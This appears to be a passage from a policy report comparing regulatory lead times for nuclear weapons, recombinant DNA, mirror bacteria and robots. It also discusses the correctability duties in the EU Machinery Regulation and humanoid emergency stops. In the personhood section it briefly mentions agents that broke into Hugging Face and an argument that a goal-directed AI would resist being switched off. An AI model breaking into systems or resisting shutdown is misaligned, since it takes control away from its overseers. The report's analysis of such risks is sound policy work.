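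| First use of the technology | August 1945, Hiroshima | August 1945, Hiroshima |
| First recognised harm or warning | 1939, Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt | 1944, Bohr's warnings of an arms race |
| First formal proposal | October 1945, the military-backed bill | June 1946, the Baruch Plan |
| First binding rule | August 1946, the Atomic Energy Act | March 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
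| Effective enforcement | January 1947, when the Commission took over the plants | 1972, when the first safeguards agreement under the treaty took effect |

The American lead time was about 15 months, and the international one nearly 26 years. The international figure treats the treaty as the successor to the Baruch Plan, although the treaty asked much less of the nuclear powers. The lead time was a little over 13 years if measured from Ireland's proposal. The 1972 date is also generous, because Iraq's secret programme came later and France and China stayed outside the treaty until 1992.

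In both columns the warning came before the first use, unlike with steamboats. Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt because they wanted the government to support research in case Germany built a bomb. But their letter did not lead to a law, and Wellerstein doubts that even the research programme depended much on them. The British conclusion in 1941 that a bomb was feasible did more to start the programme.

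International control could have kept the bomb to one country only if it had taken effect before the Soviet test, just over three years after Baruch's speech. The United States passed its own atomic energy law well within that time, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until more than 20 years after that test.

### Five nuclear states and 38,000 warheads

People who think governments can control AI often point out that they managed to control the bomb. By 1970 only five countries had tested one: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Israel had probably built some without announcing it. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970. No country had used the bomb in war since Nagasaki.

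The number of weapons is much less reassuring. The Baruch Plan was meant to prevent an arms race, but the two superpowers went from fewer than 20 warheads between them in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The usual estimates put the worldwide total at about 38,000 by 1970, many of them far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

The treaty also doesn't explain why there were so few nuclear states in 1970, since it had only just come into force. Countries such as West Germany and Japan had American protection, and many others lacked the money or the industry. By 2025 nine countries had nuclear weapons, many fewer than Kennedy had feared, but the treaty explains only part of that, because alliances and expense still mattered. Governance slowed the spread of the bomb, probably by a lot in later decades, but it did very little to limit the countries that already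 had it.

### What made the bomb easier to control

Knowledge and uranium ore were both poor things to control. Szilard's scheme to keep fission research secret failed in 1939 because one laboratory published, and the Soviet Union obtained much of what it needed from spies and from an official American history of the bomb project. Groves tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough of its own.

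Enriched uranium and plutonium were much better targets. A bomb requires one or the other, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide completely. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, five times what Bush had estimated in 1942. Governments owned nearly all the plants in the early years, so a treaty needed their consent rather than that of many competing companies. Nuclear tests are also easy to detect from abroad, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

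AI has few of these advantages. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop most of it, that its science is widely known, and that its accident risks are harder to picture than a burning city. Advanced computing chips may be the nearest thing to a scarce physical input. Additional nuclear weapons also add much less military value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but nobody can see a point at which a country would have enough AI.

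Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case, which a few different decisions might have changed. They put more weight on how officials behaved, and one of their more encouraging findings is that a very radical plan became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. Signore Galilei's essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) applies the episode to superintelligent AI and concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The later history of the bomb supports this, because governments that would never have given up their weapons agreed to inspectors in other countries' power stations.

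Partial enforcement worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because the danger grew with each new nuclear state, so every country that didn't build them made the world somewhat safer. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the countries most able to build bombs free to build more, so a similar arrangement would help less if a leading power built the first uncontrollable machine.

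## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1978

Recombinant DNA is DNA that biologists have joined from different sources, often from different species. In 1974 some of the people who had invented the technique asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments, although no accident had happened. Szilard had similarly asked physicists in 1939 to withhold their fission results, but that effort failed because one laboratory published. Biologists observed the 1974 halt, and within two years the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, had replaced it with rules. Congress never passed a general law on recombinant DNA.

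### The Berg letter

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and in laboratories. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off from putting the DNA into *E. coli*. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. They inserted the plasmid into *E. coli*, and the resistance gene worked.

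That summer, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. His committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In this paper, which became known as the Berg letter, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The second joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or similar DNA that copies itself. For other animal DNA, the committee asked only for care. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked the director of NIH to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines.

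The request was fairly easy to honour, since most research could continue and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year to review the matter. Cohen and Boyer, who were among those best able to do the experiments, both signed. The National Library of Medicine says that scientists universally observed the halt, though nobody inspected laboratories to confirm this.

### From Asilomar to the guidelines

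About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the halt. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed most of the work should go ahead, provided that containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. They divided experiments into four levels of risk and conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They deferred some experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They also realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, so that safety would no longer depend entirely on preventing spills.

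All this was still only advice, and an NIH committee took until December 1975 to turn it into detailed rules. The agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, then held a public hearing. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", while opponents in several towns threatened to get the research regulated or banned locally.

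Fredrickson also had a legal problem, because a 1969 law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of important decisions, which could take years. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 anyway and published the final environmental study 16 months later. If he had waited for the study, voluntary restraint, which was already weakening, would have had to last more than three years instead of just under two.

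### Two barriers

NIH prohibited a few experiments and assigned the rest a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and usually a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than its surroundings so that air flowed in, and P4 added airlocks, protective clothing and showers. For EK1, researchers used K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

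The reason for using two barriers is easy to see with a little arithmetic. On average,

survivors = *N* × *f* × *s*

where *N* is the number of bacteria in the culture, *f* the fraction that escapes from the laboratory and *s* the fraction of those that survive. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria. If all of them escaped from an EK2 experiment, about ten would survive. If physical containment let out only one in a thousand, the average would fall to 0.01. A laboratory could sometimes make up for a weaker barrier of one kind with a stronger one of the other, so that random fragments of primate DNA, for example, needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The calculation leaves out how dangerous a survivor would be, which in 1976 nobody knew.

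NIH (1976) announced that its guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and would go to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. University committees reviewed local projects, and NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, which mattered because few academic biologists could do without their grants.

### Laboratories outside the rules

At first the guidelines bound only NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants. The Commerce Department confirmed in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most companies decided to comply.

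Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, wanted to use bacteria to make human insulin, but the NIH guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how he hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. NIH had been strict about natural DNA because a fragment might carry unknown viral genes. An artificial gene would not, so Boyer avoided much of the suspected danger as well as the restriction.

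Britain closed the gap in 1978. It issued regulations under its existing workplace safety law, which bound companies and universities alike.

### A city council acts

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing about a laboratory that Harvard planned to build for the new research. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Mayor Alfred Vellucci as fearing that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months.

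The council also appointed a review board of local residents. According to Cambridge Day, its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and agreed that the research should continue under safeguards. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council made the board's proposals law in February 1977 and rejected Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban.

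The Cambridge City Council's ordinance required institutions to train their staff and submit a safety manual to a city committee. Its standards were only slightly stricter than NIH's, but they applied regardless of who funded the research. The council passed the ordinance less than eight months after its first hearing.

### Twelve bills in Congress

In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. The best known came from Senator Edward Kennedy. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* says it would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Kennedy's bill and the main House bill both got through committee, but Johnson records that neither reached the floor.

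The evidence was changing while Congress deliberated. NIH had written its guidelines without enough advice from experts on infection, who thought it very unlikely that anyone could turn K-12 into a germ capable of causing an epidemic. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now considered the research safe and were lobbying against the strictest provisions, especially those in Kennedy's bill.

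Supporters of legislation also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Harvard wanted it to, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how the university withdrew its support for a House bill after an amendment weakened the language on federal standards.

The guidelines probably reduced the pressure for a law. They covered most of the research, and most companies said they were complying, so a legislator had to argue for a new federal bureaucracy to deal with the rest. Voluntary restraint had given NIH time to write rules, but private laboratories continued to rely on it instead of being bound by those rules.

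### Relaxing the rules

Fredrickson admits that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision, and that he had issued them without a procedure for revising them. NIH began rewriting them in January 1977, and the new version took effect two years later, whereas the first version had been finished only 16 months after Asilomar. Environmental groups and government lawyers wanted a say in the changes, and in the meantime researchers had to follow precautions that many of them thought pointless.

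The revised guidelines exempted many experiments and set out how to make further changes, which soon followed. In January 1980, NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which was used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies. It exempted work with the strain in July 1981. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, helped propose making the guidelines entirely voluntary. In 1982 the advisory committee voted 17–3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

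### What the scientists left out

Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy "in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. They had discussed how to do the experiments safely but had largely left aside whether people should alter human genes, who would own the results and whether armies might use the technique. Many of them also had a stake in the outcome because they wanted to resume their own work. In Time's view, the conference did not calm the public, because newspapers followed it with alarming headlines.

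Defenders can reply that hardly anyone else understood the technique well enough in 1974 to raise the alarm. The first of the 12 bills arrived in February 1977, two and a half years after the Berg letter. Berg later said the organisers deliberately left out the wider questions because time was short and the applications seemed remote. NIH held its hearings in public, and in December 1978 it added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them from outside biology.

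The defence is convincing about speed but weaker on the exclusion of outsiders, because the residents of Cambridge understood the safety question within four months. They also reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which suggests that the scientists' interest had not badly distorted their judgement about safety.

Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA experiments, but the NIH guidelines may deserve little credit for that. NIH later exempted most of the same work and no epidemic followed, so the danger was probably small. Scientists showed that they could act on a warning before any harm occurred, but the episode didn't test whether their rules could contain a serious danger.

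### The five dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| First use of the technology | 1982, sale of human insulin from engineered bacteria |
| First recognised harm or warning | 1973, the conference's letter to the National Academy of Sciences |
| First formal proposal | July 1974, the Berg letter's request to NIH |
| First binding rule | June 1976, the NIH guidelines, for researchers with NIH money |
| Effective enforcement | about the end of 1977, when NIH told a Harvard Medical School laboratory to stop |

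The lead time, *L*, was about three and a half years, and enforcement began more than four years before the first product went on sale. In the table, a grant condition counts as a binding rule. If only laws counted, the first would be the Cambridge ordinance of February 1977, which covered one city. No general federal statute followed, so the last two dates in the table have no equivalent for private laboratories in most of the country.

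### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. Chemists can already make mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has yet made a whole mirror-image bacterium, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one.

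Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that kill bacteria. A mirror-image bacterium might therefore cause fatal infections and spread with little to stop it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says the group published a 299-page technical report with the warning and thought such an organism was at least a decade away. UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* says the group asked funders not to support attempts to create one, but would let research on individual mirror molecules continue.

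The danger is again hypothetical. Such a bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, and British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed shape might also make infection harder, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the news site kz24.news.

The halt has held so far. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* notes that the paper's lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror-cell research. It attributes the success to five conditions:

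- The field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain.
- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the work.
- The researchers were few enough to coordinate.
- No government had staked its competitive position on being first.
- The pioneers were willing to give up their own projects.

Mint thinks the halt needed all five conditions, but one case can't show that. The halt of 1974 held with much less agreement about the danger. Still, the second and fourth conditions help explain why a pause is harder to sustain for an AI company, which has rivals and investors to consider.

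Governments have started to follow. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, under a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report such work may lose their federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Universities with federal funding must also report such work that others fund. According to another footnote, stopping all such research would require a statute. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law and that scientists disagreed about whether one should.

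The Berg letter preceded the NIH guidelines by 23 months, and the warning about mirror bacteria preceded the 2026 American policy by 19 months. Both sets of rules depend on public funding and leave a gap for private laboratories. The comparison slightly overstates how well the scientists' method worked, because the 2026 policy carries out a presidential order on dangerous pathogen research in general and mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote. Federal agencies also have until January 2027 to publish their detailed guidance.

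The gradual relaxation of the 1970s would be much harder to repeat with mirror bacteria. Biologists became confident about K-12 partly by working with it, but containment of mirror bacteria might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a report by the research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers therefore want to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating them, and would begin by seeking cooperation with China. NIH could leave companies out of its 1976 guidelines without disaster because the danger proved small. If the 2024 warning is right, a mirror bacterium from a private laboratory would be as dangerous as one from a university.

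## Robot law written in advance in Japan, South Korea, Europe and US states

Congress regulated boilers after they had begun to burst, but several governments have tried to write rules for autonomous robots before there were many of them. These governments had to predict what the robots would be like and when people would start using them. Some of the forecasts were badly wrong, and rules that relied more on forecasts had less effect.

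### Japan's test zones

Japan began by letting cities test robots in public. A 2002 national law allowed local governments to seek exemptions from national rules, and in November 2003 the government approved a robot zone in Fukuoka and Kitakyushu. The main obstacle to testing was the Road Traffic Law. According to *Fukuoka's robot zone breeding ground for innovation*, the law had no provision for powered machines other than cars and motorcycles, so the police might stop a researcher from testing a robot in the street. In the zone, officials told researchers in advance what they had to do, and researchers could then test robots on steps and in crowds.

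Weng (2018), in *The Ideal and the Reality of Human-Robot Co-Existence*, calls the test zones a compromise. Manufacturers cannot reasonably develop a robot for open streets inside a closed building, so the city sets aside part of the open environment for them. Weng had earlier joined Chen and Sun in supporting a ban on human-like intelligence in robots, a much stricter precaution than a test zone.

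A zone also eases the Collingridge dilemma, because people can learn what the machines do while there are still very few of them. It needs hardly any forecasting, since an unused exemption does no harm if the robots never arrive.

Most of the zones were little used. Fukuoka had 65 street experiments at one count, while zones outside Fukuoka and Kitakyushu had one or two. Even 65 experiments without an accident would be weak evidence of safety. If each experiment had a 4.5% chance of an accident, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of completing all 65 without one. Researchers could learn from such tests that a robot cannot climb a kerb, but not that a million robots would be safe.

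Since April 2023, Japan's national law has allowed small remotely operated robots on pavements at up to 6 km/h, provided that the operator notifies the authorities first. The change came more than 19 years after the first zone, though for most of that time few companies had a delivery robot good enough to use.

### The Korean charter

South Korea started with ethics. In March 2007 the government announced a Robot Ethics Charter that would cover human control over robots, the data they collect and their illegal use. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* reports that the robot industry was one of the country's ten "growth engines", and that a taskforce would study what scientists elsewhere were doing before drafting the charter. Dawn's *S. Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer* describes a team of 12 scientists, doctors, psychologists and robot developers led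 by Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University. They planned to release the charter by the end of the year.

South Korean officials were in a hurry because they expected many robots. Dawn gives the national goal as a robot in every home by 2013, and Kim thought people and robots would probably be living together within ten years. Lexing (2014), a network of technology lawyers, reports a later official forecast that every Korean household would have a personal robot between 2015 and 2020. Neither the goal nor the later forecast was met. Many Korean homes have a robot vacuum cleaner, but officials had expected thinking companions.

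The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* gave the charter a legal basis in March 2008. The Act defines an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that "perceives the external environment for itself, discerns circumstances, and moves voluntarily". It describes the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use such robots, and provides that the government "may" enact it. Most of the Act promotes the industry, for example by setting up special investment companies for robotics and providing for "robotlands", areas with exhibition halls and other facilities for robots.

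In Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007), a student at Sogang University said that robot ethics would restrict developers before anyone had made advanced robots. But Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, report that the charter was still a draft 17 years later, with no formal plan to adopt it. Some scholars had published a revised version in 2018, when the Act was due to expire, but the legislature extended the Act to June 2028 without adopting the charter.

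Park and colleagues suggest that the public took little interest because most Korean robots worked in factories, where few people met them. In 2022, sales of industrial robots were still about three times those of service robots. Discussion of robots later became part of the wider debate about AI. The 2008 definition covers only mechanical devices, so a charter would not have applied to chatbots even if it had been adopted.

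The first big scandal involved Lee Luda, a chatbot posing as a 20-year-old student, which the company ScatterLab launched in December 2020. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users within a month, but it made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. By April 2021, only four months after the launch, the privacy regulator had used existing privacy law to fine ScatterLab for training the chatbot on users' conversations without proper consent. The case fits Bennett Moses's claim that law already covers new technology, although a privacy fine would not have stopped a chatbot that nobody could control.

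South Korea eventually passed binding rules for robots on public streets. In autumn 2023 it allowed outdoor robots to use pavements, subject to certain duties, as The Asia Business Daily's *[Inside Chodong] Robots Want to Work More* describes. The robot Act (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025) now includes safety certification for outdoor mobile robots, which officials can revoke, and compulsory insurance. It no longer contains the chapter on investment companies, but it keeps the article on the charter. The decree under the Act (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024) also lists a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee.

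### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for laws on robots. Only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation, so the resolution was not binding. Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. It also attached a model licence that advised designers to build kill switches into their robots.

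Parliament asked the Commission to study several options. Most of the publicity went to the idea that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. This status was meant to close a gap in liability. If a robot keeps learning after its sale and then injures someone, the manufacturer can argue that it could not have foreseen what the robot would learn, and the owner can argue similarly. An electronic person would pay the victim from its own insurance or from a fund.

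But manufacturers or owners would have to put up that money, and a legislature can make them pay without creating a new legal person. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. They argued that it was based on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do and was too influenced by science fiction. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. In 2024 the EU revised its product liability law to cover software and to require courts to take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The revised law is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

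A South Korean robotics bill of July 2017 also contained the idea of electronic persons. Park and colleagues record that the bill lapsed in May 2020, along with that parliament's other AI bills.

The European resolution relied on a vaguer forecast than the Korean charter. A draft of May 2016 warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, but the adopted text says only that this is possible in the long term. The draft also treated the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, which forbid robots to harm people or disobey them, as duties of designers, producers and operators until robots became self-aware, if they ever did. Parliament dropped the part about self-awareness, so the duties would stay with people even if robots became self-aware.

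### States that deny personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies in the state to recognise AI as a legal person, and its list also includes plants, bodies of water and the weather. North Dakota followed in 2025. To judge from these lists, legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as about AI.

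An Ohio bill of September 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it. A similar bill in Missouri failed in 2025.

Laws like these can help people keep control of AI. If an AI system cannot be a legal person, its developer cannot shift liability for an injury to a program that has no money to pay the victim. The system also cannot own the servers it runs on or sue to stop its owner from switching it off. A statute that declares AI nonsentient would also spare courts a long dispute over theories of consciousness, but it would decide only how courts must treat the machine and would not change what the machine feels, if anything.

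Denying a machine legal personhood does not make it easier to stop. An Idaho developer could fully comply with the state's law while running a model it had no way to shut down. Having no legal rights did not stop agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

An AI system might also get some of the benefits of personhood through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up an American limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to follow a program's decisions. They could then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members that could still own property and sign contracts. Lawyers disagree about whether courts would accept this. It would be simpler to keep a human director who approves whatever the program recommends. A ban on AI directors, such as Ohio's, would be hard to enforce against that arrangement.

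Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), make the opposite case, that giving AI systems rights could make people safer. If people could switch off a capable AI system with its own goals at will, they argue, the system would have little to lose by resisting. If it could own property and make contracts that courts enforced, it might do better by trading with people. This works only if the system values what it could gain by trade, expects people to keep their promises, and isn't powerful enough to take what it wants. The property it accumulated could also make it harder to control later. The argument gives legislatures a reason not to make a denial of rights difficult to repeal, though not a strong reason to grant AI systems rights now.

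### The red flag

Lawyers who write about robots often cite Britain's Locomotive Acts as a warning against strict early law. Weng contrasts them with the Japanese test zones. The Act of 1865 required a steam vehicle on the road to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It limited speed to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878. In 1896 it exempted light vehicles from the old restrictions and set their speed limit at 14 miles per hour, which the government soon cut to 12.

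The flag rule is a poor example of law written in advance, because steam engines were already hauling heavy loads along British roads when Parliament passed it in 1865, damaging the surface and frightening horses. The Act was harsh even for them, but a vehicle of many tons that moved at walking pace could still operate with a man walking in front. The rules became absurd when light petrol cars began to arrive from France and Germany, chiefly in 1895, and came under the same law. In January 1896 magistrates fined Walter Arnold for driving through a Kent village at about 8 miles per hour, four times the limit. The new Act was in force by November.

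The Acts may well explain why British carmakers started late. The delay did no lasting damage, since by 1913 Britain was making more cars than Germany, though fewer than France. But nobody knows how much was lost in the 30 years before carmaking began, when British engineers never tried to develop steam carriages they might have built.

The Locomotive Acts show that a rule can outlast the kind of machine legislators had in mind and then hinder a better one. Any technology-specific law carries this risk, whether it is passed early or late. The laws and drafts that tried to anticipate robots restricted too little, if they had a fault. Japan's zones removed restrictions, the Korean charter never took effect, and the European resolution was a request.

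### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is much closer to the kind of law that people worried about control want. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the EU adopted it in June 2023, and it is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive but keeps the same basic procedure, so manufacturers and inspectors do not have to relearn everything.

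The new part concerns machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some degree of autonomy. A manufacturer of such a machine must do the following:

- In the risk assessment, it must consider hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- It must design the control system so that the machine does not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
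- The machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

EU law already required an emergency stop on most machines. With these additions, manufacturers must make sure people can correct, limit and stop a learning machine, which is very nearly what control means in this report. The duties apply before any harm occurs, whether or not the machine is sentient or self-aware.

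An outside body must assess any machine-learning system that performs a safety function. For example, a power saw might have a camera that has learned to recognise hands and stops the blade when it detects one. Someone could lose a finger if the camera fails, so the manufacturer cannot certify the system on its own. But if a robot arm uses learned software only to pick up boxes, and an ordinary light barrier cuts the power when a person comes near, the manufacturer can usually certify it without outside help. The rule gives companies a reason to put a simple, predictable safety device around a complicated learned system, which is probably a good practice to encourage.

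The manufacturer chooses and pays the outside assessor, an arrangement uncomfortably like the American steamboat inspections of 1838. The safeguards are better this time, though assessors still earn their fees from the companies they judge. National authorities approve assessors and can withdraw that approval. A manufacturer must declare that it has not taken the same application to another assessor, and assessors must tell one another about refusals.

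The Regulation also does not define self-evolving behaviour, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers a robot that learned everything in the factory and no longer changes. Such a robot can still do something unexpected in a room unlike those in its training data. A "defined task" is easy to write down for a welding robot but not for a household robot advertised as able to help with anything. If the maker defines the task as "housework", the limit excludes very little.

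The Regulation also excludes machines designed for military or police use, and research machines for temporary use in a laboratory. It deals with machinery, so it would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were software running on ordinary servers. The EU has a separate AI Act for software. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers put on the market under the old directive.

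### Machines that fall over when switched off

Even the simplest control, the emergency stop, poses a problem on humanoid robots. When a worker cuts the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor, brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot must constantly adjust its balance to stay upright, so it falls if someone cuts its power.

The energy of the fall is at most about

*E* = *m* × *g* × *h*

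where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. For a robot of 65 kilograms with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, this is about 570 joules, the same as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly six metres. Anyone standing next to the robot could be badly hurt by the safety device.

Engineers can instead have the robot sit or kneel before it loses power, or stand still with the power on. Both kinds of stop depend on the robot's balance software, which may be what has failed. Existing standards for industrial robots are mostly written for machines that stay put without power. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Until such a standard exists, companies can keep people away from their humanoids, as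 some warehouses do, but a household cannot fence off its robot.

Standards are soft law, though they have some legal force in the EU. If the EU has recognised a standard under the Machinery Regulation, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. So the people who write standards for humanoid robots will decide much of what the law means in practice.

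In late 2025 China's industry ministry set up its own committee for humanoid standards. Its vice-chairs include founders of the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot, who know the machines as well as anyone but also have to sell them. China's binding rules from this period mostly deal with other matters. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides in general terms for closer monitoring of AI risks, but neither measure specifies how a robot must stop.

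South Korea's legislature adopted a general AI law, the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024, to take effect on 22 January 2026, according to the Goethe-Institut. The Act places extra duties, including human oversight, on businesses that use AI in areas with a high impact on people. KLRI (2025), which publishes translations of Korean statutes, lists articles on impact assessment and administrative fines. The largest fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year.

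The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists high-impact areas that include assessing students and deciding who qualifies for public services. The South Korean government can add any other area with a significant effect on human life, physical safety or basic rights by presidential decree. It could bring household humanoids under the Act without asking the legislature for a new law, which is a better way to handle uncertainty than guessing how many homes will have one by 2020.

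### The dates for the Machinery Regulation

The dates below are for the rules on self-evolving behaviour, since ordinary machines have been under EU safety law for decades.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| First use of the technology | about 2019, when robots with learned software were picking goods in warehouses |
| First recognised harm or warning | February 2017, the European Parliament's resolution |
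| First formal proposal | April 2021, the Commission's proposal |
| First binding rule | due on 20 January 2027, when the Regulation applies |
| Effective enforcement | not yet; 2027 at the earliest |

The first two dates are rough, because no single machine marks the start of learning robots. For industrial robots in general, the dates would be 1961, when General Motors began using one in New Jersey, and 1979, when one killed a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan.

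The lead time, *L*, will be at least 69 months, or five years and nine months. The EU took about 26 of those months to agree on the text. The other 43 give manufacturers, assessors and standards committees time to prepare. Legislators could shorten this preparation period in an emergency, but the assessors would then be less ready.

The Commission made its proposal 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it did not foresee household humanoids that run on language models. The duty to keep a machine correctable still makes sense for them, because it concerns what people must be able to do to the machine, not how the machine works. The limit to a defined task suits them less well, since it assumes a robot with one job.

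## Weapons banned before use and weapons still under negotiation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes military machines. The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In October 1995, its members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and on 21 November 2026 they decided to spend two more years working on an agreement that may never be legally binding.

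### Blinding lasers

A laser can blind at a power that would hardly warm the skin, because the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina. The light becomes more intense by a factor of about

(*P* / *s*)<sup>2</sup>

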